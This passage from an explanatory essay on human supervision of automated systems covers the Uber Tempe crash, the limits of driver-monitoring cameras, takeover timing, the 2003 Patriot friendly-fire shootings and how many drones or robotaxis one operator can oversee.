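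The automation in the 1993 experiment was also far less reliable than any that would be sold in an airliner or a car, since even at its best it missed one fault in eight. People have even less reason to check a system that fails less often than that.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, which did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

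The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and camera footage. The timeline here comes from the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | Where the operator was looking |
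|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Down, towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second delay before any braking | Down, then up at about 1 second |
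| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | At the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control as the operator turned the wheel | At the road |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore failed to detect that she was walking steadily across the road. The software's designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

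Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator heard nothing when the delay began. Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

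These decisions left the operator as the main safeguard. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

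She had set up the phone before the car left the garage, so the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over a long watch, doesn't explain her distraction well. She had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and she seems to have decided in advance that she didn't need to give the car her full attention. The NTSB describes such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency.

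Uber reasonably forbade operators to use phones, but she wasn't the only one to break the rule. Managers rarely looked at the video from inside the cars, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Previously, one person watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) notes that this was less than five months before the crash, and that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people. The operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her who might notice a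 hazard or a television show playing.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

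### Experts and second operators

The Tempe operator had three weeks of training, but more experience doesn't seem to give much protection against complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of complacency among air traffic controllers, in aircraft crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship, the *Royal Majesty*, on a shoal off Nantucket in 1995. The cable to the ship's satellite navigation antenna had come loose soon after it left Bermuda, and the autopilot went on steering by an estimated position. Professional officers stood watch for more than 30 hours without noticing the error, and by then the ship was 17 miles off course.

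Experts know better than novices what a failure looks like, but they have also seen the machine work correctly many more times, which may make them less inclined to look for failures.

Adding a second operator may not help much, because two people who trust the same machine for the same reasons don't watch independently, and each may also leave the checking to the other. If they did watch independently and each missed half of all failures, both would miss only a quarter. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 2000, people flew a simulator alone or in pairs. The pairs were just as likely as the individuals to miss events that the automation failed to point out.

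A second person may be more useful with a different job from the first. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. The person in the driver's seat only watched the road, while the other took notes and acted as a second monitor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a camera that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB approved of these changes but said they only began to address the problem. Nobody has measured how many hazards the second person caught.

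### Monitoring the driver's hands and eyes

Carmakers can't put a second operator in every customer's car, but they can install a camera to watch the driver. Early level 2 systems, which steer while the driver watches the road, monitored the driver only by measuring force on the steering wheel, which is a poor test of attention. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the system steered for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. A driver can also hold the wheel while reading a message, or hang a weight from it.

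Ford's BlueCruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways as long as they watch the road, which it checks with a camera on the steering column. If they look away for five seconds, the car alerts them, first with a message or a chime and then more insistently, and it brakes if they still don't look up.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how two drivers got past this check in early 2024. Both hit stationary cars at night at more than 70 mph without braking or swerving, killing three people in total.

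In San Antonio, the driver was following directions on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He spent one second in total looking ahead, and no single glance was long enough to recognise a stopped car. The software classified him as attentive throughout, because a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts its five-second timer. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and look up for 0.2, keeping his eyes off the road 96 per cent of the time, without ever triggering an alert.

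The Philadelphia driver was speeding through roadworks after drinking. The camera recorded her looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds, but one image showed a rectangular object in her hand, probably a phone resting on top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another driver look at a phone held in that position, the software consistently classified that driver as looking at the road.

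Cars that meet European standards would catch more of this behaviour. To get a top rating from Euro NCAP, which tests new cars for safety, a car has to issue a warning after the driver looks away for three seconds. It also has to detect short glances away that add up to ten seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a car that met this standard would probably have warned him more often. He might not have responded, because BlueCruise had already alerted him twice in that half minute, the second time eight seconds before the crash, and he went back to the screen.

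A camera also can't detect what a driver is thinking about. The NTSB cites research in which drivers saw a hazard ahead but expected the car to deal with it. In these two crashes, that expectation would have been wrong. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control doesn't respond to stationary vehicles, because Ford was concerned that the system would misidentify signs and bridges as stopped traffic and brake suddenly. The owner's manual doesn't mention this. The separate emergency braking system didn't activate either, and Ford said it wouldn't expect the system to activate in such conditions. Like Uber, Ford had reduced false alarms by leaving a rare and dangerous situation to the driver.

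Fatal crashes are a biased sample, because nobody investigates the journeys on which an alert made a driver look up in time. The NTSB considers Ford's combination of camera and steering sensor better than a steering sensor alone, but it would prefer cars whose design keeps drivers involved. One approach is to let the driver share the steering, so that the car holds its lane less precisely and the driver can feel its imperfections. Research suggests that this keeps drivers more engaged, much as variable automation kept the volunteers checking their gauges in 1993. But it works only when drivers have their hands on the wheel, and customers may not want to pay for a system that steers slightly worse.

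The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In March 2026, the NTSB, which cannot set rules itself, recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, require systems that add up short glances away from the road and can tell when a driver is looking at a phone instead. NHTSA presented early results of its own research on driver monitoring in November 2025, and WardsAuto reports that its defects office also opened an investigation into the BlueCruise crashes. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

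Regulators also lack basic data. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum. Carmakers must report serious crashes involving level 2 systems, but Tesla accounted for about 85 per cent of the reports between July 2021 and December 2025, mostly from data its cars transmitted automatically. The NTSB concluded that crashes in other makes probably often go unreported.

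### When worse supervision still means fewer accidents

A more reliable machine can make accidents rarer even if its operator is out of practice or has largely stopped watching. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 hours and its operator catches 80 per cent of the failures, which leaves 2 uncaught in every 10,000 hours. If engineers improve the machine so that it fails only once in 10,000 hours, and the operator then catches only 20 per cent of the failures, an average of 0.8 go uncaught over the same period, 60 per cent fewer than before.

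If a machine fails *f* times per 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches a share *c* of the failures, then *f*(1 − *c*) go uncaught. For example, if a machine fails once per 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 80 per cent of failures, 0.2 failures go uncaught in that time. An improved machine that fails only 0.1 times per 1,000 hours would be safer even with nobody watching it. At that catch rate, cutting failures by more than a factor of five outweighs a complete loss of supervision.

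The result depends on how good the original supervisor was. If that supervisor caught 99 per cent of failures, only 0.01 failures per 1,000 hours went uncaught, and the new arrangement lets through eight times as many. Engineers would have to make the machine more than 100 times as reliable for it to be safer even with a supervisor who caught nothing. Automation that removes frequent, easily caught errors may therefore do little for safety if it also makes people less likely to catch the rest.

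Counting failures also gives them all equal weight. If the improved machine's uncaught failures are, on average, more than 2.5 times as harmful as before, the total harm exceeds the original level. That could easily happen, because engineers tend to fix common faults first, and the rare ones left may be worse. In a car, a common fault may be a clumsy lane change, while a rare one may be driving into a stationary vehicle at 75 mph. If the remaining failures are three times as harmful, the total harm rises by a fifth, even though there are fewer accidents.

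People may also use a better machine more. If they use it for 3,000 hours where they used the earlier one for 1,000, the number of uncaught failures rises from 0.2 to 0.24. The extra hours could still save lives if they replace more dangerous manual driving.

All these calculations depend on the share of failures the supervisor catches, which gets harder to measure as the machine improves. At one failure in 10,000 hours, an employer would have to record half a million hours of work to observe 50 failures. Airports avoid this problem by using software to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, which tests the screeners and also gives them something to find. A carmaker can't leave a stopped car on a motorway to test its customers. It can use a simulator or a test track, but people there know they are being tested and will probably watch more carefully than on an ordinary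 drive.

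## Whether an operator can understand and take over in time

An operator who is watching carefully can still act too late. After noticing a problem, the operator has to identify it, choose a response and carry it out, and there may not be enough time to do all of this.

### How much time a rescue needs

A takeover, in which control passes from the system to the operator, can prevent harm only if

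*time before harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + communication delay*

The time before harm runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment harm would occur if nobody acted. The time to act includes the machine's response, such as the time a car needs to slow down.

Suppose that a car is travelling at 110 km/h when its software hands control to the driver, with a stationary lorry five seconds, or 153 metres, ahead. If the driver needs three seconds to notice, understand and decide, the car covers about 92 metres in that time, leaving 61. Stopping takes about 67 metres of hard braking on a dry road, so the car hits the lorry at about 32 km/h. If the driver takes one second longer to start braking, it hits at 81 km/h.

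The picture has to reach a remote operator, and the operator's command has to travel back. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a remote driver who is otherwise just as quick loses half a second. The car travels 15 metres in that time, and as a result it hits the lorry at just over 60 km/h.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also asked the seven driverless-vehicle companies about these delays in early 2026 and published the following one-way figures.

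| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| Aurora | No figure given |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds on average, 500 at worst |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from vehicle to staff, 80 in the other direction |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | No figure given |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States, 250 for staff overseas |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but add that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, where delay matters less because the vehicle keeps driving itself while it waits for advice. Several companies told Markey that their vehicles often stop in a safe place if they can't reach the staff in time. Delay matters most when staff steer, as Tesla's can at up to 10 mph. At that speed a car covers about 2.2 metres in half a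 second, enough to hit a pedestrian who steps out beside it. Regulators therefore most need the figure for Tesla's delay, which is missing.

### Situation awareness

Faster networks can shorten the communication delay, but they don't help an operator understand the situation. Mica Endsley's standard definition divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next.

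In the example of the lorry, a driver at the first level sees a dark shape with red lights. At the second, the driver realises that the lorry is stationary and that the car isn't braking for it. At the third, the driver predicts that the car will reach the lorry in five seconds and that a motorcycle coming up in the next lane will be alongside by then, so braking is safer than swerving. Someone who has been driving for the past ten minutes already knows about the motorcycle, but someone who looks up from a film has to find out about everything at once.

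Researchers mainly measure situation awareness either by freezing a simulation and asking people what is happening in it, or by asking people afterwards to rate their own awareness. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite a comparison of the two. Answers given during the freeze reflected how accurate people's knowledge was, while the self-ratings had more to do with how confident they felt, so an operator can feel well informed and be wrong.

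### Experiments with operators out of the loop

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had students work on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces the judgement of human experts. They varied how much control the students had over the decisions, then made the program fail so that the students had to decide alone. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Students who had more control lost less awareness.

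The students had no second task to distract them from the navigation. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking, because people take in less when they receive decisions than when they make them.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They divided tasks into four successive functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given function or also handled later ones. For each measure, they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if the measure always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls.

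| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and people return to manual work | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. But people tended to understand less of what was happening and to do worse after a failure. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to felling trees: "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

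The 2014 analysis found the sharpest break between systems that analyse information and systems that also choose what to do. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is less reliable because only two of the six experiments contributed to it, but it fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation. Drivers who follow a satnav's spoken instructions don't have to think about where the roads go, as they would if it showed them the traffic and left them to choose a route.

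Onnasch and her colleagues found no threshold below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. They recommended that operators keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a return to manual work is a serious concern.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study process plants, doubt that this advice applies to experts. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and those four gave little support to the trade-off. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then reported a test with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness increased with automation, and the researchers found neither the expected fall in workload nor the expected harm to performance after a failure.

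Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this test never failed. The crews used a computer system that guided them through procedures, with either manual control or one of three degrees of automation. The "failure" was a plant valve that didn't close, and the computer system still worked and could help the crew deal with it. The situation awareness test had operators identify the important readings, which experienced operators may be able to do without knowing their current values. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

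These objections are convincing about takeover. An operator who takes over from a failed autopilot has lost the automation that was helping, while the nuclear crews still had theirs. But their result is encouraging for a different and common emergency, in which equipment breaks but the automation keeps working, as when a drone loses a motor and the software keeps it level while the operator looks for somewhere to land. How badly experts cope when their automation fails is still poorly measured, because most of the experiments in which it actually failed used students.

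### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have run far more of these tests with car drivers than with nuclear operators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond when an automated car needs them to take over. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and age made no consistent difference.

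Average takeover times and their spread also rose together, so conditions that slow the typical driver make takeover times less predictable. Suppose that drivers who are watching the road take three seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If their times followed a bell curve, about one in 40 would need more than six seconds. If reading a message doubled both figures, about one in 40 would need more than 12. A carmaker that allowed all drivers only the average time would give half of them too little time. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) note that their meta-analysis used averages, that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers.

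Experiments may also overstate how quickly drivers would take over on an ordinary journey. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for example, participants at Delft University of Technology experienced nine takeovers in a simulator at 100 km/h. They worked on a memory exercise while the car drove, and were told to drop it as soon as a takeover request came. This is a sensible way to compare how much time different drivers need, but the participants knew that requests were coming and had practised responding. A car owner who has gone six months without a request might not be expecting one or be practised at responding.

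Judging takeovers by response time alone can rank a worse one above a better one. For example, when a lane ends, one driver might grab the wheel after 1.5 seconds and brake so hard that the van behind almost hits the car. Another might take four seconds to check her mirror and find a gap, then change lanes smoothly.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) warns that faster takeovers are not always safer. It recommends looking at how hard the driver brakes, how close the car comes to a collision, and how much distance it keeps from the vehicle ahead. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) measured drivers' reaction times separately from the quality of their takeovers, which it assessed using the drivers' own ratings and objective measurements. Its drivers took over in nine situations,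 which combined three traffic densities with three activities other than driving.

Drivers who have more time generally respond later and take over better, presumably because they use the extra time to look around. The time to act in the inequality should therefore run until the car is safely under control. If designers measure only until the driver's hands touch the wheel, they will count some takeovers as timely even though the driver doesn't yet know what to do.

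### The aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003

Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Investigators could examine what the operators did with the time they had, which is rarely possible.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles from the 1970s. Safeguard operated at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works at lower altitudes, where radar tracks are more ambiguous and mistakes more likely. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, had helped to show that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When the US Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

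In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the Patriot system against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which came too fast for people to direct each step of an interception. The Army considered this a success and began to rely on automatic mode, while also training crews less and staffing them with less experienced people. Hawley advised caution in a 1992 paper but, by his own account, "got nowhere".

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait just before three in the morning on 23 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent a signal asking the object to identify itself and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.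 That minute is longer than the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues give for vetoing a launch in automatic mode. The Ministry says the crew launched the missile but does not name the mode.

A minute was enough for the crew to notice the symbol, decide and fire, but they had no way to discover that the symbol was wrong. The Ministry's board of inquiry identified several clues that might have helped.

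| What could have revealed the Tornado | Why it didn't |
|---|---|
| Its reply to an encrypted identification signal | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, and its crew didn't know |
| An unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used | The battery didn't have the codes loaded |
| A wider picture of the airspace from battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
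| The computer's own classification | Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them |
| A change in the aircraft's flight path | The crew fired first |

The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their practice had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not false alarms. US Central Command found no negligence. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew had followed its rules.

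After this, Hawley writes, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In the second incident, electromagnetic interference made the radar report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile, but it found the F/A-18.

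The tactical director either didn't know the mode or forgot it in the rush. An order that sounded like preparation served as consent to fire, which nobody had meant to give. The commanders' safeguard required a human decision but didn't ensure that people understood what they were deciding. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and doubts that the launch crew knew it had hit an aircraft.

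The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the shootings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Nobody had properly worked out which tasks the automation left to people, or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the operators' training, which consisted largely of drills, didn't cover this. An Army board considered Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft after 12 years of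 concentrating on ballistic missiles.

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged that Patriot's automatic operation, displays and software would have suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for the war. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. American batteries fired in only 11 engagements, and two of those were against friendly aircraft. For a crew deciding whether to believe a hostile symbol, two errors in 11 engagements is a more relevant figure than two in 41,000 sorties, and it gives little reason to trust the system without question.

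The Board recommended more operator control, along with new displays, software and training to support it. Operator control takes time, however. After the second shooting, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a unit to ask, so Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

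### Designing for the time available

A designer can satisfy the inequality by giving the operator more time, most simply by warning earlier, or by making the operator's work quicker. If the car in the first example had warned its driver 15 seconds before reaching the lorry instead of five, the driver would have had almost 13 seconds to think before braking. Wang and colleagues cite research in which two-stage warnings improved drivers' situation awareness and reduced their stress, compared with a single alert. But a car can warn early only of what it can foresee, such as roadworks on its map, and it can't warn at all of a lorry that its sensors fail to detect.

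The type of signal also matters. In Wang and colleagues' own experiment, 18 people monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They rated their situation awareness higher with a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were than with screens alone, and their workload didn't rise. They also found the drone harder to monitor than the car, since hazards could come from above and below. The result is encouraging, but it relies on self-ratings, and participants only had to report hazards, not avoid them.

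In a staged handover, the operator takes back one part of the job at a time. A car might prompt the driver to put down the phone and look at the road, then to take the wheel, and only then hand over control of speed. Meanwhile, it keeps its lane and its distance from other traffic. This suits a planned takeover, such as the one at the end of a motorway, but it depends on the automation still working. A car that has lost its forward radar can't safely keep its distance while the driver gets ready.

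Displays can help an operator understand a problem faster if they show what the system is about to do and where it may be wrong. On the Tornado crew's screen, the symbol for an anti-radiation missile did not indicate that a descending aircraft could fit the same criteria. A better display might have listed both possibilities and noted that the battery lacked the coalition's identification codes. In the second incident, a message such as "making a launcher ready will fire on this track" would have made the order's effect clear to the director. Since the shootings, the Army has taught crews to question the system's classifications. Displays that give these explanations still have to be brief, because the pilots in Vogl and colleagues' experiment understood their situation better with the sparser of two displays.

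Slowing the machine down often helps more than improving the display. If the car approached the same lorry at 55 km/h instead of 110, it would take ten seconds to arrive and need only a quarter of the braking distance. The driver would have almost nine seconds to notice, understand and decide, instead of less than three. Making actions reversible also gives people more time. Patriot operators could abort a missile after launch, but only if they realised their mistake while it was still in the air. An AI agent that moves files into a recoverable folder instead of deleting them may give its user days to restore them.

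Sometimes no design leaves a person enough time, and the machine has to respond by itself. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that a battery facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles needs a high degree of automation, because operators who tried to direct every interception could be overwhelmed. The same argument supports automatic emergency braking in cars. But an automatic response depends on the machine recognizing the danger correctly, and the harm from a false alarm differs greatly between the two cases. A car that brakes for a shadow usually just jolts its passengers, though a driver close behind may hit it. The F/A-18 was destroyed by a response to a ballistic missile that did not exist. Before leaving a decision to a machine because people are too slow, designers therefore need to know how often it will act on a false alarm and how much harm that will do.

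## How many systems one person can supervise

An operator supervising several machines may be busy with one when another gets into trouble, and the second then has to wait. The number of machines one person can supervise therefore depends on how often each one needs attention, how long the attention takes, and how long a machine can safely go without it.

### Fan-out

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back. A machine that repeatedly runs alone and then gets help goes through a cycle lasting NT + IT. In that time, the operator can complete (NT + IT)/IT interactions, one for each machine, so the largest number of machines is

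*fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1*

If a drone can fly alone for ten minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of help (its interaction time), fan-out is 600/30 + 1 = 21. While the first drone flies alone, the operator has just enough time to help 20 others. Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise fan-out to 41.

This is an upper bound because it assumes that each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Real drones need help at irregular moments. The table shows what happens if both times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions) and the operator helps the drones in the order they get into trouble.

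| Drones | Share of the time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 7 seconds |
| 10 | 46% | 19 seconds |
| 15 | 67% | 42 seconds |
| 21 | 87% | 95 seconds |

With 21 drones, each one waits more than a minute and a half for 30 seconds of help, even though the operator is idle 13 per cent of the time. That wait is acceptable if the drone is hovering but not if it is descending towards a wire.

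Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In this example, that threshold would limit the operator to 15 drones.

### Machines that wait for help

Even the table assumes that the operator notices every problem at once. Cummings and Mitchell add the time a machine spends waiting (WT) to the time the operator spends on it:

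*fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1*

An average wait of 30 seconds would cut the fan-out in the drone example from 21 to 11. Machines may queue while the operator helps another one, or the operator may not have noticed that a machine needs help. The operator also needs time to recall what the next machine was doing, which Cummings and Mitchell count as part of the interaction because they couldn't measure it separately.

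The formula arguably penalizes time spent in queues too heavily. While one drone waits in a queue, the operator is working on another, and the interaction time already includes that work. Penalizing the time a problem goes unnoticed makes more sense, because the operator could be helping the drone then.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Unexpected events required them to change the drones' plans seven times in a quiet half-hour session and 13 times in a busy one. Each used one of four versions of the software. The simplest listed the schedule as text, while the most automated armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

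Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the quiet session and 72 per cent in the busy one. Some participants left a drone circling because they had forgotten to fire, and others let one fly into a danger zone. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits from the busy session, their estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by 36 to 67 per cent. Even with the most automated software, which should have required little waiting, the estimate fell by 36 per cent.

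One version of the software, which predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, made matters worse. Participants focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones and struggled to control even the four they had. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, but they suggest that an employer who calculates staffing from how long each problem takes to fix will overlook the largest delay.

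### Larger fleets and swarms

When a person already supervises too many machines, adding another can reduce what the team achieves. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, had 16 people direct two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze-like building. Participants had eight minutes to bring out as many of 22 objects as they could, and they lost a point for every robot still inside at the end.

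Scores were highest with four to six robots and lower with eight. Participants with eight robots could have left two idle and matched the score for six, but only three people used fewer. Most sent in more than they could manage, then spent the last minute trying to get them out. Employers evidently can't rely on people to recognise their own limit, which is a reason to set it for them.

Better displays may raise the limit. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six experienced drone pilots a headset that showed a miniature city with their simulated drones flying around it. The drones inspected buildings by themselves for seven minutes, while the pilots rerouted them and dealt with problems such as a lost GPS signal. The researchers paused the simulation three times per session to ask the pilots what was happening.

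| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, as rated by the pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet, out of 532 | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The larger fleets inspected more of the buildings, but their pilots knew less about the drones. Each drone in the largest fleet inspected fewer points, but some may have been running out of points to inspect, since the fleet had covered about 90 per cent of them by the end.

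With five drones, the pilots had time to improve the routes, but with 15 they mostly left the software alone and responded to alerts, and one described repeatedly running through a mental checklist. The same pilot called five drones "comfortable" and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. A study of six pilots in short sessions can't establish a safe number. Still, an employer who looked only at the last row of the table would choose 15 drones, and the pilots would then know much less about each drone's condition when something went wrong.

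One person can supervise many more machines if they don't have to deal with them one at a time. In *Can a single human supervise a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots?* (2023), Julie Adams and colleagues studied a single commander who directed a swarm of ground robots and drones in DARPA field exercises at US Army training sites. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

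This is consistent with the experiments in which six robots were enough to occupy one person. Fan-out assumes that every machine needs its own share of the operator's time, but a swarm commander can give one order to a whole group and let the software divide the work. If 100 robots form five groups, the commander has closer to five things to supervise, at least until individual robots start to fail in different ways.

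Robots also join and leave during a mission, which changes the operator's workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload.

When a clip had a few more drones than the one before, participants generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number hadn't changed. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over. These effects disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy then fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. A supervisor taking over a colleague's drones might therefore do better to accept them a few at a time. The evidence for this is modest, because spotting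 a missing drone in a short clip is a small part of the job and software can usually do it.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 robotaxis

A robotaxi company can have dozens of vehicles for each remote worker, because these workers only answer requests and don't watch the cars. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. The 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

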